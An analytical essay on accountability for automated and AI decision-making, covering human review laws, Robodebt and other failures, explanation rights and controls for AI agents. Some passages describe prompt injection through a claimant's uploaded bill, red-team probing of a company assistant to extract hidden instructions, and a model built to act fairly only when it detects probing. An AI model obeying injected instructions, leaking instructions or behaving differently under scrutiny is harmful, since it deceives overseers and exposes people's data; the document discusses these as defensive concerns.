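ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes SB 947's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, as saying that no worker should ever be "fired or disciplined by a robo boss". However, corroborating a decision is a smaller task than making one. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker who was late 12 times. A reviewer who checks the timecards and finds 12 late arrivals has corroborated the output without having to ask whether a worker with a sick child deserves another chance. SB 1120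 comes closer to the view that a person must decide, because the clinician has to reach the conclusion about the patient. California has since gone further for medicine with another bill, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

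Public law has long had a version of this rule. When a statute gives an official discretion, the official must exercise it personally unless the statute, expressly or by implication, lets someone else do so. Since *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have broadly allowed civil servants to decide in a minister's name, because the minister remains answerable to Parliament for what they do. It is doubtful whether that reasoning extends to software, which no minister can discipline. The safer course is for the legislature to explicitly authorise software to decide, as Australia did for some decisions about registering business names.

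The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how requiring a human decision can go wrong. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. An official discussed the request with him and then typed some details into a template. A computer produced and sent a letter that the official never read. In that letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars, which it described as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest and pursued him for the rest.

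All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt, but two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an overt act. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much. The letter therefore contained no decision on the interest, and the office was free to make one later. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

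Duncan Kerr, dissenting, wrote that officials could not disown an apparent decision on the basis that it differed from what they had in mind. He compared Celantano to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that, given how much agencies now rely on automation. His view is more convincing, because an agency that sends thousands of generated letters will sometimes send one that no official intended.

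The ruling let the tax office use a rule that protects people from unthinking decisions to avoid being bound by its own template letter. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay damages for what its chatbot said. The court did not consider Pintarich's arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, because he raised them too late. It would be fairer to let the person affected challenge a decision because no human made it, but bar the organisation from using the same ground to escape its own promise. Kerr's reasoning leaves room for this, since he pointed out that even a defective decision often has practical effect until a court sets it aside.

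### What makes involvement meaningful

A person who lacks information, competence, time or the power to overrule the system is hardly deciding. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 cover most of these conditions. Under them, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should consider all the relevant data.

The person deciding needs evidence beyond the model's output. A bank clerk could follow or ignore a SCHUFA score but couldn't check it, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had weighed the factors. The person also needs competence in the kind of case being decided. A dermatologist is a licensed physician but may be the wrong person to judge a request for heart surgery, which is why SB 1120 requires competence in the specific clinical issues.

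Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive requirement. The hypothetical insurer described earlier has two reviewers for 600 files a day. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, they need 50 hours a day and have 16, so the insurer would have to employ seven reviewers. But if the model recommends refusal in 120 of the 600 cases, reading those properly takes ten hours, which leaves six hours for the other 480 files, or 45 seconds each. By concentrating on refusals, as SB 1120 does, the insurer could properly read the file of every claimant who stands to lose, without hiring anyone. It would have to count reduced payments and long delays as refusals too, because they can do much of the same harm.

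Reviewers can have the formal power to overrule the model and still find it too much work to use, if disagreeing takes much more effort than agreeing. The insurer could ask reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree, and stop judging them by how many files they close. Experiments on reviewers suggest that even someone who meets all four conditions may defer to a model whose output looks confident, so the conditions are a minimum.

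### Somebody to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the human in an automated system may end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

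One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to understand what was wrong. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots. She argues that automation had contributed to their failure by leaving them little practice at flying by hand, then returning control to them at the worst moment. The insurer's reviewers are in a similar position, because their names are on refusals they had no time to check.

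Defenders of human decisions can reply that the person who decides need not be the one who pays for mistakes. The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that controls the data, Article 26 places duties on the deployer, and SB 947 penalises the employer. An organisation can therefore have a named person make and explain the decision while bearing the cost of mistakes itself.

That answers the objection about legal liability, but the employer can still dismiss the reviewer, and a medical board can still discipline a doctor who signed a denial. Bovens's principle of judging individuals by their actual contribution would help, provided someone can establish what that contribution was. The insurer should record how long each reviewer had, what evidence they could see and whether they had asked for more time. If the records show 96 seconds per file, the manager who set the quota should have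 to explain the refusal.

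## The view that people affected are owed reasons and an appeal

On this view, someone who loses a benefit, a loan or a job must be able to find out that a system was involved, learn why the decision went against them and get a mistake corrected. This holds whether a model or a clerk decided, and whether or not a court would later award damages. Each part depends on the others. An applicant who knows that software refused her loan, but not why, can only guess what to dispute. Finding out that the lender recorded the wrong income doesn't help her unless somebody has to correct it.

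### Due process when software decides

Danielle Citron argued for this view as it applies to American government agencies in her 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*. The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away their liberty or property. Citron argues that automation can leave both procedures in place while removing most of their value.

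Much of her evidence comes from CBMS, the software Colorado used to manage public benefits. Its programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. The system reported "Eligibility Denied" without giving a reason, such as income or living arrangements. In 2005, one family received 71 conflicting notices about their Medicaid health coverage in six months.

Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the streets. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps. A caseworker enters her details and answers whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. CBMS decides that she isn't homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives. CBMS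 kept no record of how it reached a result, so neither the woman nor the official hearing her appeal could tell whether the error was in the facts about her or in the programmed rule.

Citron's main remedy is an audit trail that records the facts and the rule behind every step, and who entered the facts. She would also teach hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies would have to test their software on hypothetical cases and publish the code, with exceptions such as national security.

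All this costs money, and American courts consider cost when deciding how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including the expense. If an expert would charge $20,000 to examine the code and the woman stands to lose $1,000 a year in food stamps, a judge who looked only at her case would refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people, correcting it once restores $2 million a year. Citron therefore argues that courts should count all the cases the software will decide. This is the strongest part of her article because it turns the usual complaint about automation, that it repeats one mistake everywhere, into a reason to spend more on each challenge.

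The constitutional guarantee doesn't bind a private insurer or employer, but a private firm's software can also misapply a rule in thousands of files, and the customer can see no more of how it works than the woman could with CBMS. A customer can sometimes go to a competitor, which is a reason to limit the duty to give reasons and an appeal to consequential decisions, but not to drop it.

### Robodebt

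Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand.

The tax office had records of each person's annual income, but benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, says that when a difference between the two sets of records remained unexplained, the agency used averaging. In effect, it assumed that the person had earned an equal share of the annual income in every fortnight.

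Suppose a man earns 26,000 dollars from July to December, then leaves work to study and claims a benefit from January to June. He earns nothing while claiming and reports this truthfully. For simplicity, assume the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above 200.

| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
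| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 | 100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | 500 | 500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | 0 | 5,200 |

He owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 5,200 dollars. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, according to an article in The Conversation by Professor Whiteford, who analysed welfare records for the later inquiry. He found that very few recipients with any income had a stable income all year. The share ranged from less than 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments.

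A wrong estimate would have done less harm if officials had checked it before acting. According to a passage from the official inquiry's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously spoken to the recipient, examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under the scheme, recipients received an income figure and had to supply details to contradict it, or face a debt and potentially an automatic 10% penalty. The man in the example would owe 5,720 dollars unless he could find his old payslips. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed evidence from jobs they had left many years before.

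ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Amato's case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to a settlement of 1.2 billion dollars. Australia eventually answered for its system's acts, but only after people had spent years paying money they didn't owe.

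A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" and found that the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law (Schneider, 2023, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

Recipients could appeal, which is the most awkward fact for this view. Some did, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average alone didn't prove a debt. The department generally accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. Because the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, later recipients couldn't know that someone had already won with the same argument.

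The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended ways to address this gap. It said officials should identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and refer them to senior staff, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-tier decisions. The agency should not normally pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. Where government automates decisions, people should have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation on the department's website, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Citron had proposed much of this 15 years earlier.

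In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials investigated the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no information about why the model had given a high score. The authority could demand repayment of a full year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The model only selected applications for investigation. Officials made the later decisions under a harsh recovery policy, so a right to reasons that covered only fully automated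 decisions might not have applied.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it inadequate. Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the dispute was over how much it had to reveal.

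The court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender could, for instance, tell an applicant that she would have passed if its records had shown one change of address in the past year instead of three. If she had moved only once, she would then know that the address record needed correcting.

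Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever it would expose a business or trade secret. This seems right, since otherwise the company that made the decision would also decide whether anyone could examine it. But the review adds delay, and someone refused a ten-euro phone contract may not think the answer is worth waiting for.

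### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado, whose benefits software was Citron's main example, has legislated on automated decisions twice. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required organisations using high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. It would also have required them to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal with human review.

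Businesses objected to the breadth of the 2024 act's risk-management duties and to its impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026). A working group convened by Governor Jared Polis spent six months on a replacement, Reed Smith (2026) reports. The replacement also had support from outside business. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) lists the state's ACLU and a disability coalition among those who testified in favour. The 2024 act never took effect, according to GLACIS (2026).

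The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), approved on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Its duties apply when a system is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means the system's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options.

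That test works well for a recruiter who reads only the 100 applications a model ranked highest, because the ranking counts. But the act excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review. A summary that leaves out the one fact in an applicant's favour may therefore determine the outcome without triggering any duty.

Before using a covered system, the organisation must give clear notice, which can be a prominent public notice or link. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information.

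The Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) quotes a supporter as saying that people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The statute doesn't clearly guarantee that. An applicant learns what role the software played and what kinds of data it used, but the statute omits the 2024 act's duty to state the principal reasons. The reviewer of a decision must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the statute doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to see them. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the content of these disclosures and could close much of the gap.

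The right to correction has a similar limit. If a landlord rejects a tenant because screening software confused her with an evicted person of the same name, the tenant can have the record corrected. If the record is accurate but she thinks the software gave it too much weight, she can't demand a new score, because the act doesn't require correction of opinions, predictions or scores. She can ask for human review, which the landlord must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and access to relevant evidence beyond the output, and must not simply default to that output. Two reviewers with 96 seconds per file could hardly meet that standard. However, Colorado treats insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms as complying with the act in their insurance business.

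Organisations must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied. These may include version numbers and logs of changes, but the act doesn't require the step-by-step record that Citron wanted. An organisation can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so, and unlike EU law, the act doesn't require it to give the material to a regulator or court. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

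### Notice rules elsewhere

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that apply more narrowly but sometimes provide a stronger remedy. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the system worked and how they used its output. People can also opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if someone who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

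Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is much weaker. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty covers decisions made by a program and those in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. Someone refused a loan could learn from the policy that the lender automates such decisions, but nothing about her own refusal. If the rule had applied to Robodebt, the department could have complied by adding a paragraph to the privacy policy on its website.

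Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes closer to what Citron proposed. It applies to federal departments and covers both systems that make decisions and systems that help officials make them. A department must assess a system's likely impact and publish the results before using it. It must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them, and the requirements are stricter where the impact is greater. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal government policy and doesn't apply to banks, landlords or private employers.

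### Explanations that mislead

Critics object that an explanation can be plausible and false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how easily this can happen with two popular explanation methods, which feed a model altered versions of a person's data and measure how its output changes. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule when it detected altered data. The explanations attributed the decisions to irrelevant features. A lender could use the same technique to hide discrimination. Even an honest lender could mislead people by accident. For example, an applicant told that another 200 euros a month would have secured her the loan may take a second job, reapply and fail because the lender has since updated its model.

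This is a good reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a decision was fair, but a weaker objection to using explanations to find mistakes. If the Robodebt letters had stated that the department had divided each person's annual income by 26, many recipients would have seen the mistake at once. They needed to know only which facts and assumptions the model had used about them, not how it worked.

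Citron's audit trail also needs adapting for machine learning. It suits software like CBMS, which applies a written rule at each step, but a machine-learning model may have no such rules to record. The organisation can still record the model's version, input data and output. When someone corrects a fact, it can rerun the same version with the corrected data and see whether the result changes. This shows the applicant whether the error affected the result, though not how the model produced it. If the model is unfair to people whose data are accurate, rerunning it won't help, and the reviewer has to judge the case on the original evidence.

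### When few people appeal

A right of appeal helps only the people who use it. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that patients with plans sold through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients did appeal. These figures cover all denials, whether automated or not, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even so, many correctable refusals appear to stand because nobody challenges them. People who are ill, poor or ashamed of owing money may be more likely to give up.

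Better notices could raise the number of appeals, but probably not enough. A more promising answer, which follows from Citron's point about shared faults, is to require the organisation to find the cause of each error discovered on appeal and search for other files with the same fault. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 500 people because of one misread rule, and 1% of them appeal. If the organisation corrects only the appealed files, five people get their money. If it also has to search for the same fault elsewhere, the first successful appeal can help all 500.

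An organisation that automates decisions should therefore have to do more than answer the person who complains. It should have to trace each upheld appeal to its cause, reopen similar cases without waiting for requests, and stop collecting disputed money in the meantime. It could find those cases using the same records it uses to explain individual decisions. A right to appeal is a poor substitute for evidence, so where a system's output is only an estimate, as in Robodebt, the organisation should check the facts before it acts.

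## The view that the organisation owes control of its system

Compensation, explanations and appeals come after a mistake, and some mistakes can't be undone. An insurer can pay a claim it wrongly refused, but it can't recall a medical file its system emailed to a stranger. People who put control first therefore argue that an organisation should not give a system any authority until it knows what the system can read and change, which rules bind the system, and how to stop it.

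The other views also depend on control. An insurer that can't tell which model refused a claim, or on what data, can't explain the refusal to the claimant. A reviewer's approval means little if the system can pay without it. A court can order compensation, but a company whose software has emptied its accounts may be unable to pay.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sets out in detail what control involves. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The framework is advisory. In its case studies, companies describe their own systems, so the studies show how a control can work but not how often it fails. Bucci and Lu's draft on delegated authority, still at version 0.1, covers the technical ideas in more depth.

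### What the system can reach

An organisation can't control a system it doesn't know it has. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply across an organisation and nobody manages them centrally. It proposes a central register of every agent and its permissions, with each agent tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is weak because no one can hold a supervising agent to account. The register should therefore name a person for every entry. At the insurer, this might be the head of claims, who would approve changes to the model and be the person to contact when it goes wrong.

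The owner then needs a map of the data the system can read, the records it can change and the outside systems it can contact. An agent with read-only access to a database can't corrupt it but can still leak what it reads, especially if it keeps a memory between sessions. The map should also show where untrusted material enters and how far it travels. Security engineers call this taint tracing. At the insurer, claimants' emails and photographs are untrusted, and the map would show their path from the inbox to the model's payment decision.

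The next step is least privilege, which IMDA recommends enforcing with access controls rather than instructions. A model instructed not to open medical files may open them anyway, sometimes because an attacker has manipulated it, but it can't if its account has no access to them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, went further with the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees, so an attacker who extracted everything the agent had would get none of that data.

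Each agent also needs its own identity. Because the insurer's model uses a senior clerk's login, its payments are recorded as the clerk's, and nobody can suspend the model without locking the clerk out. IMDA would have the insurer give the model its own account and record whether it was acting independently or for a particular person.

However, an account name doesn't prove which model is running behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a digital fingerprint of the model and checks on its behaviour, so that nobody could secretly swap in another. The proposal is meant for open networks of trading agents, but an insurer that buys its model from a vendor has a similar worry.

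### Limits on money and time

If a fault makes the insurer's model pay all 400 small claims at the 500-euro maximum, 200,000 euros goes out in a day. The limit on each payment doesn't help, because every payment is within it. A daily cap of 20,000 euros, the most one clerk could pay out, would stop the model after 40 payments.

But the cap has to leave room for ordinary business. If all 400 claims are valid and average 180 euros, the model should pay out 72,000 euros a day, and the cap would stop it after 111 claims. The insurer could raise the cap to 80,000 euros, but then the fault would run for 160 payments. It would be better to release the money in blocks of 20,000 euros and have someone examine a sample before releasing the next block. That takes three checks on a normal day, and no more than 20,000 euros can be paid out before someone has a chance to notice the fault.

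A cap on payments protects only the insurer. If a fault made the model refuse valid claims, the insurer would pay nothing and the cap would never take effect. Claimants need a limit on refusals, such as an alarm that halts the model once it has refused twice as many claims as usual. Even then, as Bucci and Lu acknowledge, a system can stay within every limit and still treat people badly if the organisation chose the wrong limits.

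Terminal 3 also limits its payroll agent by time. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that is valid only for that run. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use and what expenses it may accept, and caps total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything else and logs the attempt.

### Approvals and refusals

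IMDA's framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, and its examples of irreversible steps include deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Taken literally, this would require someone to approve all 400 small claims, defeating the purpose of automating them. Elsewhere, the framework gives a more practical example, requiring approval only for payments above a set amount.

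Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorts its own IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

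The case study's claim that errors in the first group do no lasting damage, because every action is reversible, seems too optimistic for password resets. The company can reset a password again, but it can't undo what an impostor read in the meantime. An organisation should judge reversibility by an action's consequences, not by whether someone can restore the old setting. Approval also helps only if the approver catches mistakes, and experiments on reviewers give some reason to doubt that this happens.

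The check itself can fail, for example if the service that tracks the insurer's daily cap goes down. Bucci and Lu argue that a system that can't confirm its authority must not act. They also say it should confirm that authority both when it logs in and when it acts, since a manager may have withdrawn permission in between. If the insurer's model can't confirm that it may pay a claim, it should leave the claim open and pass it to a person rather than reject it. When delay does harm, as with a request for urgent medical treatment, stopping is safe only if somebody is available to take over.

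### Records, withdrawal and a plan for failure

Bucci and Lu would have a log record each action, the authority behind it and the version of the policy in force. A log that records only a payment of 480 euros doesn't show whether the model was authorised to make it. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete records of failures. An investigator should rely first on the recorded inputs and actions, since a model's own explanation may be unreliable.

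The owner must be able to withdraw the system's permission at any time. Bucci and Lu point out that a payment may already be under way at that moment, and the organisation should decide beforehand whether to let it finish.

The last control is an incident plan, which sets out who may switch the system off, who tells the people affected and how the work continues. Organisations can easily neglect the last part. The insurer's model handles 400 claims a day and a clerk can handle 40, so replacing it would take ten clerks. The insurer's two reviewers already have 600 other files. IMDA warns that staff may also forget how to do the work by hand once agents take it over. A manager who knows that switching off the model will leave 400 customers a day waiting may be tempted to keep it running. The insurer should therefore include trained backup staff in the cost of automation.

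### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the insurer's claims agent approves a payment and asks a second agent to write to the customer. The claims agent can read the whole file and pay up to 500 euros. The second agent needs only the decision and the customer's name and address, so it should be able to read only those and should not be able to make payments. Engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation". No agent may pass on more authority than it holds.

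Common tools make this difficult. Many services let software act for a user by issuing an access token, a digital pass that lists what the holder may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents don't change once a service has issued it, and that a chain of agents may need several nested tokens. In their example, a coding agent hands a task to a ticketing agent on behalf of a developer. Bucci and Lu add that when a system can't pass on just part of its authority, people may share their full credentials instead.

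Ibrahim and Li propose checking an agent's authority each time it acts. An employee could, for example, let an email agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network. Every action would have to satisfy both the agent's own limits and those it inherited from whoever gave it the task. They measured how much the extra checks slow a system down, but on large synthetic sets of permissions rather than in a working company.

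Narrowing each agent's authority doesn't rule out harm from several agents acting together. If one agent can change a customer's bank details and another can pay claims, neither can divert money alone, but an attacker who influences both can redirect a payment. Companies have long given such powers to different people. The insurer should check for dangerous combinations of agents, as an auditor would with staff, and IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually.

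### Using someone else's access

A system with wide access can use it on behalf of someone who lacks that access, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose an employee who is allowed to see only property data asks the company's assistant about a hotel's revenue. If the assistant can read everything and answers anyone who asks, the employee effectively has the same access as the assistant.

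City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test its internal assistant for this fault. The testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business. They logged in as users with restricted access, steered conversations towards topics those users weren't allowed to see, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the assistant partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

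IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The assistant should therefore look up each answer with the permissions of the person asking, not its own.

An outsider can exploit the same weakness without an account. A claimant could upload a repair bill containing hidden instructions for the insurer's model to send over another customer's file. This is called prompt injection. When Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that operates a computer, it sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when instructed to.

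Ibrahim and Li argue that prompts alone can't reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has powerful tools. A sounder defence is to let the model open only the current claimant's file. The hidden text might still mislead the model, but the model couldn't send anyone else's file. The text might also cause the model to pay a false claim, but the payment limits would contain the loss.

### Entering someone else's website

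Agents also enter systems that belong to other organisations. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026, raised the question of whether a customer's permission is enough to allow this. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the web browser Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon could have blocked the agent if Comet had signalled when an agent was active, but Perplexity chose not to have the browser do so, according to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*.

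Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction because she thought Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Mondaq, *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026).

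The appeals court set the injunction aside. The statute covers anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Its reasoning depended on Comet's design, in which the Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that they worried Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

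At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested another view, that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia). That description would better fit an agent that runs on its maker's servers and connects to the shop directly, so a court might rule differently on an agent designed that way.

The court decided that Perplexity was probably not the one that accessed Amazon's computers, so the ruling doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. The court confined its decision to computer-access law and the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and left other claims open, including tort claims, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling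 in place on 10 September.

Organisations that use agents should probably treat the ruling as a warning. If the user of an agent is the one who enters a system, an insurer whose agent logs in to a repair garage's ordering system may itself be entering it, whatever the agent's vendor has promised. The insurer should ask the garage first and have the agent identify itself. The drug company MSD avoids many such problems by keeping agents built into a vendor's software on that vendor's own platform, unless MSD decides otherwise.

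### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, their guidance on managing the risks of models. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance describes keeping an inventory of models, making named people responsible for each stage, generally validating a model before its first use, and monitoring it afterwards. Banks should validate the models they buy too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The agencies call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. An expert who can report a fault in the insurer's model but can't get anyone to fix it isn't providing effective challenge.

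The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies expect each bank to work out suitable controls. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that this leaves bankers to solve many of the hardest problems themselves. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

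Oddly, the guidance covers a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the score, refuses the loan and writes the letter. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's. Extending the guidance to agents would help, but validation mainly tests whether a model performs as expected, so it could easily miss that the model is using a senior clerk's login.

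### Written rules and real practice

Explicit rules can also affect the honesty of the people who give the instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people delegate the reporting of die rolls to a machine, knowing that higher reports would earn them more money. Most participants who wrote explicit rules for the machine stayed honest, but most of those who set only a general goal, by choosing how far it should favour profit over accuracy, did not.

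In a die-roll experiment, people could profit from cheating by giving a machine a vague goal, without telling it to cheat. A manager who tells a claims model to "reduce payouts" is in a similar position. The experiment differs greatly from insurance work, but its result is a good reason for organisations to make managers state the rules they want and to record who set them.

However, an organisation's written rules may not describe how it really decides. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that documented authority routinely differs from the authority people exercise, and that human judgement has quietly made up for the difference. Suppose the insurer's rules require a manager to approve any claim above 500 euros, but everyone knows that a senior clerk approves claims of up to 800 when the manager is away. A model that follows the written rule will leave claims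 between 500 and 800 euros waiting for the manager, while one trained on past decisions may learn the clerk's shortcut, along with others that nobody would defend in public.

This objection is strong against copying the rulebook into software but weak against setting limits. Before automating, the insurer can compare a few months of decisions with its written rules and have a senior manager resolve each difference by changing the rule or ending the practice. Leaving a difference unresolved is risky because a court may find that managers who tolerated the clerk's practice gave implied authority for it.

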